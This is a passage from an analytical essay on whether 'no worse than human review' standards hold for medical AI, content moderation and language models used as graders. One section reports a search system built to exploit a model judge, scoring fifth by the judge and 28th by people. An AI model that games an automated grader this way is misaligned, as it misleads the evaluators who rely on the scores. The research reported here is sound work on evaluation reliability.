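Peck had made much the same argument for TAR in *Rio Tinto*, and it has the same weakness here. The memorandum acknowledges that there is little precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals, so the state was using a poorly measured baseline.

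The memorandum acknowledges the other differences. An emergency doctor without the full record can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know the patient's history. It also concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. It argues that Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs already excludes those for which a record would matter most. But it also proposes that Doctronic should have recent blood tests on file before renewing some drugs still on the list, including the anticoagulant apixaban, and recommends removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

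A better argument for the pilot is access to care. The memorandum cites estimates that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that failure to take medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. If faster renewals keep people on drugs they need, a slightly higher error rate could be worth accepting, just as the FDA accepts a wider margin for a drug with other advantages. The state would still need to decide how much higher the rate could be, and measure both the errors and the benefit.

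Utah had little of that evidence in the spring. About three months after launch, the pilot was still in Phase 1, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The absence of serious incidents is weak evidence of safety while the number of patients is small. If none of the first 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%.

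The initial 12 months ended in October 2026, and the agreement allows one extension of up to a year. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) still listed Doctronic among the state's pilots on October 9. By then Utah had added three more. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), they cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the new pilots could eventually operate without human review.

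Starting a treatment requires more judgment than continuing one, so the acne pilot needs its own evidence, however good Doctronic's results turn out to be. The new pilots have outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), which could remedy one of the main weaknesses of the Doctronic agreement.

### What medicine has that discovery lacked

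Medicine's main advantage over legal discovery is that later outcomes can reveal mistakes. A cancer missed on a mammogram often grows until a doctor finds it, and that diagnosis doesn't depend on the judgment of whoever read the mammogram. In discovery, a missed document usually stays in the producing party's files, so the mistake is unlikely to be noticed.

This advantage doesn't extend to every medical task. The IDx-DR researchers used expert graders rather than waiting to see which patients lost their sight. If a patient on an unsuitable blood pressure drug faints and falls months after a renewal, perhaps nobody will connect the fall to the renewal. Outcomes also take time. MASAI enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and published its main result more than three years later. By then, a hospital might be buying different software.

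The burden of proof also differs. A drug company that can't rule out the loss of M1 has not shown that its drug works, so weak evidence counts against the company, whereas in *Schulte* it counted against the plaintiffs. Utah's approach lies between the two. Doctronic didn't have to prove non-inferiority before it began, but it must report to the state every month, and the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

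Liability can give a company another reason to find its own errors. IDx-DR's manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

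Checks can also continue after a medical system goes into use, but small samples can miss rare errors. Suppose Doctronic's system handles 1,000 renewals a month in Phase 3 and five are inappropriate. A 10% sample would miss all five in about 59% of months, and a 5% sample in about 77%. The system may also change. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates and says that clinical outcomes will feed back into training, so the Phase 3 version may differ from the one physicians checked in Phase 1. Software needs new tests after a substantial update, unlike a pill, whose formula stays the same after its trial.

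### Where medicine has the same weaknesses

Many studies of medical AI avoid the wait for outcomes by using past cases. In a retrospective reader study, doctors and software interpret the same stored scans, and researchers compare both sets of answers with the known diagnoses. The doctors may lack the patient's history and earlier scans, and they know that no patient depends on their answer. Both conditions could make the human baseline lower than doctors' performance in a clinic.

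Researchers often use a much higher rate of disease in these sets than a clinic would see, because otherwise they would need a huge number of scans. Suppose a system has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. If half of the patients in a set have cancer, 94% of the system's positive results will be correct, but that falls to about 11% in a screening program like MASAI's, where about 0.8% of women have a detectable cancer.

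When clinicians are the reference standard, a system loses credit for avoiding a doctor's mistake and gains credit for making the same one. Document review has both problems too. A panel of independent experts can reduce the first. For the second, researchers need evidence such as a biopsy, a better scan or the patient's later outcome, which doesn't come from the same kind of judgment.

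## Does the standard carry over to content moderation?

Content moderation means checking posts against a platform's rules and acting on violations, often by removing them. As in discovery, reviewers look for a few items in a huge collection, and companies justify automation by comparing software with those reviewers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has announced that its AI must do better than current methods before taking over, which is a stricter test than "no worse". But Meta runs the tests itself and has published few results.

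### How platforms divide the work

Large platforms usually start with classifiers, programs that score each post by how likely it is to break a rule. Depending on the score, the platform may remove the post, send it to a person or leave it alone. A language model can also read the written policy and explain its decision. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes one division of labor, in which models decide the easy cases but only supply reasons to a human expert when a case depends on culture or unclear intent.

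A moderator can wrongly remove an acceptable post or miss a violation. A wrongful removal is usually more serious than retrieving an irrelevant document in discovery, because it silences somebody. "No worse than human review" therefore needs two margins, one for each error, because a single score can hide a failure on either. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of 13 systems, includes two models, Llama and OLMo, that make opposite errors. One flags too many harmless posts and the other misses harmful ones, but accuracy and F1 don't reveal this difference.

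### The tests Meta and Pinterest set themselves

Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over work from outside contractors during the next few years. The company mentioned repetitive reviews of graphic content, and areas such as scams and drug sales where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still make the riskiest decisions, including those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

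According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and lets AI take the lead only once it has "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". Each model must also meet "specific accuracy benchmarks".

This combines a relative standard with an absolute one, and the relative standard requires the AI to outperform existing systems. That baseline is unclear, because existing systems include contractors and older software, which are probably easier to beat than Meta's best reviewers. Meta doesn't say how much better the AI has to be, what the accuracy benchmarks are, or whether each language is tested separately. Its own experts train the models and validate their performance.

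The early results have the same gap. Meta says its AI caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, with a mistake rate over 60% lower. The first figure could mean recall rose from 10% to 20%, or from 45% to 90%.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, describes the 90% as the share of the review workload for certain formats that Meta wanted AI to handle by the end of the year.

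In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI often removed posts it shouldn't and struggled with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports both accounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Both could be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average without doing better in every test. Suppose human reviewers make 90 mistakes on posts in major languages and 10 on posts in smaller ones. If AI makes 72 and 15 instead, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes in the smaller languages rise by half.

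Pinterest has a test that looks more like non-inferiority for the language models it uses to estimate how often users see posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that Pinterest launches such a measurement only if the model's results are within set tolerances of the majority vote of three human reviewers. The tolerances differ by policy and work much like the margin in a drug trial. Pinterest hasn't published them, and its own staff do the checking. It uses these labels only to measure violations, not to remove posts, so passing the test doesn't show that the model could replace moderators.

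### YouTube in 2020

YouTube gave up much of its human review at short notice when the pandemic sent its reviewers home. Normally, its software flagged videos and people then assessed them. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes how the company chose to let software remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check.

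| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About half as many as in the next quarter | Under 3% of removals |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

Software was the first to detect 95% of the videos YouTube removed in the second quarter, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). For the first quarter, Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* gives 6.1 million removals, while TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million. The lower figure fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled.

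YouTube removed about twice as many videos as before. It restored about four times as many, because both the number of appeals and their success rate doubled. A removed video was therefore about twice as likely to be restored.

That is good evidence that removals became less accurate, but it isn't a clean comparison of software with people. YouTube also deliberately accepted lower accuracy on violent extremism and child safety to remove more harmful content, and removals in those areas more than tripled. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded.

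Appeals are also a poor measure of wrongful removals. Half of the appeals succeeded, but the restored videos were at most 1.5% of removals, or about 171,000. A company could truthfully report either percentage as an error rate. The real rate could be well above 1.5%, because few people appealed. Uploaders had less reason to appeal because YouTube generally didn't issue strikes (penalties against accounts) for videos it had removed without human review. The real rate could also be well below 50%, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

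In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. Appeals in the spring of 2020 probably reversed only a small share of the removals those reviewers would have prevented, although YouTube may not have removed everything its software flagged.

YouTube said in August 2020 that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most impact. It had not published how many violations it missed in either quarter, so outsiders could not judge whether the extra removals were worth the extra mistakes.

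### What the Digital Services Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" for their automated moderation, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. They must also report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed.

The largest platforms have further duties, set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*. Article 42 requires them to break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language. They must also report how many human moderators they have for each language and describe their qualifications, linguistic expertise and training. The Act doesn't prescribe particular qualifications. Article 37 requires a yearly independent audit. Article 20, which also covers other online platforms, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions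 on complaints. *Transparent, Rapid and Contextualised?* (Enarsson, 2025) concludes that EU law in effect requires a mix of automation and human oversight.

None of these provisions sets a minimum level of accuracy, and Article 15 requires an error rate only for automated moderation. That requirement is nearly the reverse of Peck's position in *Rio Tinto*, that software should face no higher standard than manual review. But the result is similar, because human moderators' mistakes still go unmeasured, so a reader can't tell whether the software is worse than they are.

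The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that it doesn't specify which posts a platform should test or whose judgments count as correct, which allows deficient reporting. The ordinary meaning of accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is also unsuitable when violations are rare, for the same reason that agreement is unsuitable in document review.

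Publishing a human error rate alongside the automated one wouldn't be enough either, because platforms tend to give software the easy cases and people the hard ones. If software is wrong 2% of the time and people 10%, the people may still be more accurate on every kind of case. A fair comparison requires both to judge the same posts.

Counts of removals can also mislead. Twitter's last transparency report before its 2022 sale listed hate speech among the categories on which the company acted most. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all from one day in September 2022. Three trained native speakers coded each tweet under Twitter's policy. On average 0.29% were hateful, and about 80% of those were still online five months later. Hateful tweets were only slightly more likely than harmless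 ones to have disappeared.

The staffing figures that the Act requires were more useful. Tonneau and colleagues took the numbers of moderators that X, formerly Twitter, reported for six of the languages, and simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people review the highest-ranked ones. With that many moderators, the system would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hateful tweets, measured by likes, replies and shares. About 1,000 moderators would have greatly reduced exposure in German, but Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many.

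### Language models against moderators

Two studies did have people and models judge the same material. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos in about a dozen languages, with roughly a third in English. The researchers worked for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos. The videos came from three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

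The human reviewers had an F1 of 98%, compared with 91% for the best models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of those models, had slightly higher recall than the reviewers (98% vs. 97%) but lower precision (84% vs. 98%). It cost $56 to run, while the human review cost $974.

The scoring favored the reviewers because their own labels were the reference standard, except where a senior colleague who checked a sample corrected them. Reviewers at TREC 2009 had the same advantage. The models are also well out of date.

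Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, used a more independent reference standard. Policy experts labeled a set of posts for adult content, and the researchers then scored ordinary reviewers and several models against the experts. They published only the differences from a single human reviewer, a relative standard in its purest form. But there are enough differences to work out roughly what the absolute levels must have been:

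| Labeler | Recall | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One human reviewer | 75% | 13% | 89% | 81% |
| Majority of three reviewers | 79% | 10% | 91% | 85% |
| GPT-5, instructed to balance errors | 89% | 30% | 81% | 84% |
| GPT-5, instructed to avoid wrongful flags | 65% | 13% | 88% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructed to balance errors | 98% | 61% | 69% | 81% |

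One reviewer missed about a quarter of the violations. The balanced version of GPT-5 scored higher on F1 than that reviewer and almost matched the three-person majority, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many acceptable posts as the one reviewer did.

About 58% of the posts in the test set broke the rules, which makes wrongful flags look less important than they would be on a real platform. If the same error rates applied to 10,000 posts of which 1% were violations, GPT-5 would find about 14 more violations than one reviewer and wrongly flag about 1,600 more acceptable posts. The actual number of wrongful flags would probably be lower, because Pinterest deliberately fills the test set with unusual and borderline cases. Tian and colleagues also note that the company's live systems combine several methods.

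### Who notices a missed post?

A requesting party in a lawsuit receives the other side's documents and has good reason to check whether any are missing. People whose posts a platform removes have a similar motive to look for errors, but they can only reveal wrongful removals. Nobody is notified when the platform leaves up something it should have removed. Users can report posts, but as Dobi and colleagues explain, they don't report many harms, and some people seek out the forbidden material. At Pinterest, confirmed reports correlated only weakly with how often users saw violations.

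The posts that a platform misses are often public, so outside researchers, unlike a requesting party, can run something like an elusion test without the company's cooperation. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes one for the social network Bluesky, in which two of the researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. They also judged that 16.3% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe. Those are only two people's readings of the rules, but the study measured both kinds of error. Such checks depend on access to data, which Tonneau and colleagues say platforms have been restricting.

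The Twitter audit also shows how low a relative standard may be. Twitter's mix of people and software left about 80% of hateful tweets online. A system that removed 25% of hateful tweets, with no more wrongful removals, would have improved on that practice but still performed poorly.

Better results were possible, but not through automation alone, because neither GPT-5.1 nor the specialized classifiers could combine high recall with high precision. The best classifiers did place about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their rankings. Only about one in 22 of those top-ranked tweets would have been hateful, too few to justify removing them all, but people could have reviewed them. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English this way would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. That estimate gives regulators a better standard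 than Twitter's past performance, because it shows what a reasonable effort could have achieved.

### Changing rules and uneven mistakes

A comparison with human moderators can go out of date quickly. The requests in a lawsuit may narrow through negotiation, but platforms keep rewriting their rules, and users invent new code words to evade them. When Pinterest changes a policy, its experts relabel the test set, and the company rescores its reviewers and models. Tian and colleagues note that engineers can change a model's instructions in seconds, while retraining a global workforce is slow and expensive. A model might therefore beat human moderators just after a rule change and lose its lead once they learn the new rule.

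Mistakes in moderation also tend to cluster, as they can in document review. The moderation clusters often follow language or identity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examines reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves without hostility. The moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed example as harmful, and models built for moderation did no better overall than general-purpose ones. In the Zefr study, all six models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, and they generally did worse on non-English videos.

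Human review is also an uneven baseline. Tonneau and colleagues cite research showing that both human and automated moderation silence people who describe their experiences of racism. In their simulation, the reported staffing levels left hateful tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated, while English, French and German users got meaningful protection. Because there was so little human review in Arabic, mediocre software could easily be "no worse" in that language.

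A platform would need to compare people and software separately in each language and for the groups most exposed to mistakes, with one margin for wrongful removals and another for missed violations. The breakdown in Article 42 provides part of this for software, but only in the official languages of the EU, which don't include Arabic.

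## Does the standard carry over to AI systems used as graders?

Developers have to grade huge numbers of answers from AI systems, and many of the questions have no answer key. They often use a language model as the grader, which is known as LLM-as-a-judge. The usual justification is that the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another. Roitblat and colleagues made nearly the same argument for document review in 2010.

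*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how the use of models as graders spread. Developers tried models because human grading was slow and expensive, and human graders disagreed. Once the models matched people well enough on many open-ended tasks, developers also used their grades to filter training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the scores it receives. A grading mistake can therefore affect how the next model is trained, as well as distort a published score.

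### The MT-Bench result

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three ways for a model to grade. It can read two answers to a question and pick the better one or declare a tie. It can give a single answer a score, for example out of 10. It can also be given a correct solution to grade against, which helps most in subjects like math.

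MT-Bench consists of 80 two-part questions on writing, reasoning, coding and other subjects. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs. So did GPT-4, then one of the strongest models. These are the results for the first part of each question:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Two random judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement, ties excluded | 85% | 81% | 50% |
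| Agreement, ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

GPT-4 matched the human baseline on both counts. But the usually quoted 85% excludes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. Some of the excluded comparisons were ties only because GPT-4's verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time.

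Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were close to nearly 100% when one was much better. The average is high partly because the six models included some weak ones. Developers usually want to compare similar models, so the 70% figure is more relevant to them.

Researchers still use this result to justify other judges, although GPT-4 has long been out of date and a result for it on chat questions is poor evidence about another model grading something else. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), which compares systems for answering questions about meetings, cites it as a reason to think model judges reasonably reliable. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, also cites it but warns that agreement varies with the task and the human raters' expertise. The study also mentions two small judges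 whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's.

Some researchers check their own judge, but not always against people. In one test in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored only 15 of the 54 collections of code. A model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39, so the agreement figures mostly measure how well one model agrees with another.

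### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal way to decide whether a model may replace human annotators, the people who label or grade items. They recommend at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items. The test works like this:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Ann, and use the other annotators' labels as the reference standard.
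2. On each item, see whether Ann or the model is closer to the others. The closer one gets a point, and if they tie, both do.
3. Work out the share of items on which each gets a point. Then subtract an allowance, ε, from Ann's share, because the model is cheaper.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than Ann's reduced share. If so, the model beats Ann.
5. Do the same for every other annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

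Suppose that, on 100 items, Ann is closer to the other annotators on 18, the model is closer on 10, and they tie on 72. Ties count for both, so Ann's share is 90% and the model's is 82%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers Ann's share to 70%, and the model's 12-point lead is significant (p ≈ 0.01). An allowance of 0.1 lowers her share to 80%, and the model's 2-point lead is too small to be significant. If the results for the other annotators are the same, the model fails with an allowance of 0.1 but passes with 0.2, even though Ann was closer more often.

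The allowance is a non-inferiority margin, and its size often determines whether a model passes. When Calderon and colleagues tried different values, nearly every model passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every model failed with one below 0.05. They suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves the most money. But experts often do the work where mistakes have the worst consequences, which is a reason for a smaller allowance, and the researchers do list those consequences among the things to consider. In the FDA's method, the margin can never exceed the old drug's benefit, however cheap the new drug is.

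The study covered six models and ten sets of human labels. On nine of the sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. On the tenth, MT-Bench, no model passed even with an allowance of 0.2. This doesn't prove that models were worse than people, because the set had only 120 items with about two annotators each, so the reference standard was often one person's opinion. Still, the benchmark that researchers cite as evidence of parity between models and people did not justify replacing people under this stricter test.

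### What a pass establishes

If a model passes, it is about as useful as one more annotator from the same group, on similar items and after the allowance for cost. That is a good reason to let it fill a vacancy on a panel, but a weaker reason to let it replace the panel. Suppose three people each label 80% of items correctly and make independent mistakes. Their majority vote will be correct on about 90%. Replacing them with a single model that is also correct on 80% would roughly double the error rate, from 10% to 20%.

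An overall pass can also hide failures on part of the task. In a set of skin lesion images, all the models tested passed on features involving color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In another set, people gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Only Mistral passed on consistency. It also gave mostly top scores, but its scores across the whole set had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Much like the imaginary reviewer who selected nothing in the Verizon study, it did well by giving the most common answer. Calderon and colleagues propose a weighting to correct for this.

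They also warn that researchers could choose weak annotators on purpose to make a model look good. To counter this, they propose publishing how well the annotators agree with one another and using a smaller allowance if agreement is poor.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a successor for cases where different people label different items. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's and measure how far agreement falls, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The model may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by no more than 10%.

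The test covered 20 sets of labels and 18 models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.7 Flash and two versions of GPT-5.6. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95, or 47%, though this gave each model several chances to pass. Results varied greatly by task, with every text model passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews and none passing on persuasion.

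One dataset, a collection of small photographs, had known correct labels, and the average person labeled 94% of the photographs correctly. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test picks out accurate models when people are nearly always right.

The test fails when people hardly agree. If human alpha is 0.05, disagreement is 0.95, so the model may lower alpha by up to 0.095. Replacing one of the three people with a model that answers at random removes the agreement in two of the three pairs and cuts alpha to about 0.017. That is a fall of only 0.033, so the model would pass a large enough test. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when human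 alpha is at least 0.2.

### Essay scoring and a minimum level of agreement

Testing organizations had dealt with this problem long before language models, because they used software to score essays. Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out the thresholds used at Educational Testing Service, the organization behind the GRE and TOEFL exams. The measure is a form of kappa that counts large differences in score more heavily than small ones. The software has to meet two conditions:

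- Its agreement with human scores must be at least 0.70.
- That agreement must be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.

| Agreement between two people | Agreement the software needs |
|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 |

When human raters agree closely, the relative condition is harder to meet than the fixed minimum, and it stops a company from replacing excellent raters with merely adequate software. The fixed minimum is the stricter condition when raters agree poorly, so software can't pass just by matching bad raters. A similar rule in discovery would have stopped a party from justifying poor software by pointing to poor reviewers.

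But both conditions measure agreement with raters, so software can still pass if it shares their mistakes, such as rewarding length.

### Replacing relevance assessors

Researchers in information retrieval, which supplied much of the evidence on document review, now disagree about using models as judges. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) reports that making the relevance judgments for one part of TREC typically takes six contractors two to four weeks. Ian Soboroff works at NIST, which runs TREC, but the views in the paper are his own.

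Supporters of model judges rely mainly on rankings. They score the same search systems twice, once with human judgments and once with a model's, and compare the two orders using Kendall's tau. If the two orders disagree about a share s of all pairs of systems, and there are no ties, then:

τ = 1 − 2s

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means that half of the pairs are in the opposite order. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) compared human judgments with those of a tool called UMBRELA. The two sets of judgments ranked 75 entries to TREC 2024 with a tau of 0.89, so only 5% or 6% of the pairs were in the opposite order. The researchers concluded that the tool's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well systems perform.

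Agreement on individual documents was much lower. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) reports a kappa between 0.42 and 0.50 for UMBRELA and human assessors on five earlier TREC collections. The rankings can still match because mistakes on individual documents tend to average out over many searches, provided the mistakes don't favor particular systems.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalyzed the 2024 data. Their first objection was that weak systems are easy to tell from strong ones, which raises tau. They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's judgments to reorder its own results before UMBRELA graded them:

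| Systems compared | Tau, original systems | Tau, after reordering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 5 | n/a | −0.40 |

Among the top 20 original systems, the model's judgments ranked 24% of the pairs in the opposite order from people's judgments. That is a serious weakness, because researchers mainly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones. But people had judged only 27 of the searches, and systems that perform similarly are hard for anyone to rank. A second team of people might also have reordered the top 20. Clarke and Dietz don't give the tau between two human teams for those systems, which they would have needed to show that the model was worse than human review.

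The simulation supports their second objection, circularity, which doesn't depend on that comparison. After reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's judgments but 0.68 to 0.72 by people's. Reordering had also consistently improved the systems' scores by people's judgments, so UMBRELA was good at finding relevant material. But it was no longer a good measure of the systems, because they had already used its judgments.

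The simulation is an extreme case, but Clarke's team had entered a real system built to exploit a model judge. It ranked documents using GPT-4o's judgments, without access to UMBRELA's, and placed fifth when UMBRELA judged the results and 28th when people did. A system can therefore gain from this effect without using exactly the same judge.

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had already raised this danger and considered two replies. The judge might be too expensive to use as a search engine, or it might have information that the search engine lacks. The first reply fails if developers use the judge only to reorder a few results at the end, as Clarke's team did. The second is better, and it suggests deliberately giving the judge such information.

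Soboroff points out that finding relevant documents and judging their relevance are the same task. If a model were the best judge of relevance, developers would use it as the search system. An experiment he published in 2001 shows what can go wrong. He marked documents as relevant at random from those the competing systems had retrieved, and the best systems appeared to be the worst. Later researchers worked out that the random choice had favored documents that many systems found, whereas the best systems did well by finding documents that others missed.

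### Screening studies for a literature review

Researchers who review a scientific literature face a task much like discovery. They search databases, discard most of the results after reading titles and abstracts, and read the remaining studies in full. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and models on 1,131 records for a review of how people interpret one another's gaze. One researcher screened all the records, a team of four trained students split the same records among themselves, and the models made seven complete runs.

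| Screening method | Recall | Share of records kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two human methods and two GPT-5.4 runs | 82.3%–82.9% | 42.2%–45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 66.8% | 34.6% |

The two GPT-5.4 runs in the first row received the records in files of about 100. When the same model received all 1,131 records at once, it missed a third of the eligible studies. Evidence that a model does no worse than people therefore applies only to the setup the researchers tested.

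The GPT-5.4 runs closely matched the people, but the results don't establish non-inferiority at a narrow margin. The lead researcher found 262 of the 316 eligible studies and the first GPT-5.4 run found 261. Each found about 45 that the other missed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points worse for GPT-5.4 to 6 points better, so GPT-5.4 would pass with a 10-point margin but not with a 5-point one. Figalová and colleagues set no margin and didn't test for non-inferiority.

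These recall figures are also probably too high. The lead researcher read a study in full only if at least one of four screening methods had kept it: the researcher, the student team, the first GPT-5.4 run or a Gemini 3 run. Together they kept 922 records, and the full text was available for 859. Nobody checked the 209 records that all four had rejected, so any eligible studies among them aren't counted as missed. If 20 of those records were eligible, the lead researcher's recall would fall from 82.9% to 78.0%.

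The omission may also distort the comparison. A later run can't get credit for finding a study that all four earlier methods rejected. One later GPT-5.4 run kept 13 of the 209 rejected records. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant, but two should have gone forward for a full reading. The researcher whose screening was under test also made the final eligibility decisions, which probably favored that researcher.

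As in discovery, checking the rejected records would have given a better estimate of recall. The researchers could have read all 209, which is fewer than the 543 ineligible studies they read anyway.

Although the recall figures were equal, the human reviewers' misses also overlapped less than those of the two GPT-5.4 runs. The lead researcher and the student team had only six misses in common among the 316 studies, so together they found 98%. The two GPT-5.4 runs had 40 misses in common and together found 87%. The runs disagreed on 94 records, although the model and instructions were nominally the same, but a second run was still a poor substitute for a second person.

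### When the graded system is better than its grader

Comparison with people works best while people are clearly better at the task than the systems they grade. Once a system overtakes its graders, scoring it by agreement with them marks some of its correct answers wrong, as happened to the perfect system in the earlier example of a flawed reference review. Soboroff argues that no system can score higher than the answer key, so he regards "super-human" scores on such benchmarks as measurement error.

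The alternative annotator test has the same limit. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the test's ideal judge always gives the annotators' majority answer. A model departs from that ideal whenever it is right and most of the annotators are wrong.

A ceiling doesn't necessarily put systems in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 85% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and we score two models by how often they agree with it:

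| Model | True accuracy | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model, mistakes unrelated to the judge's | 85% | 74.5% |
| Old model, two-thirds of its mistakes shared with the judge | 85% | 90% |
| New model, mistakes unrelated to the judge's | 95% | 81.5% |

The new model scores well below its true accuracy, but it still scores higher than the old one if neither model shares the judge's mistakes. It scores lower if the old model does share them, perhaps because the old model and the judge come from the same developer. Soboroff's argument proves that a better new model can't get a perfect score, but not that it will necessarily score lower than the old one, as he claims.

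If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these error rates into the estimate, and says that most existing evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes. In the simplest version, a judge accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If it accepts a share a of all the answers, the model's true accuracy is:

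(a − f) ÷ (t − f)

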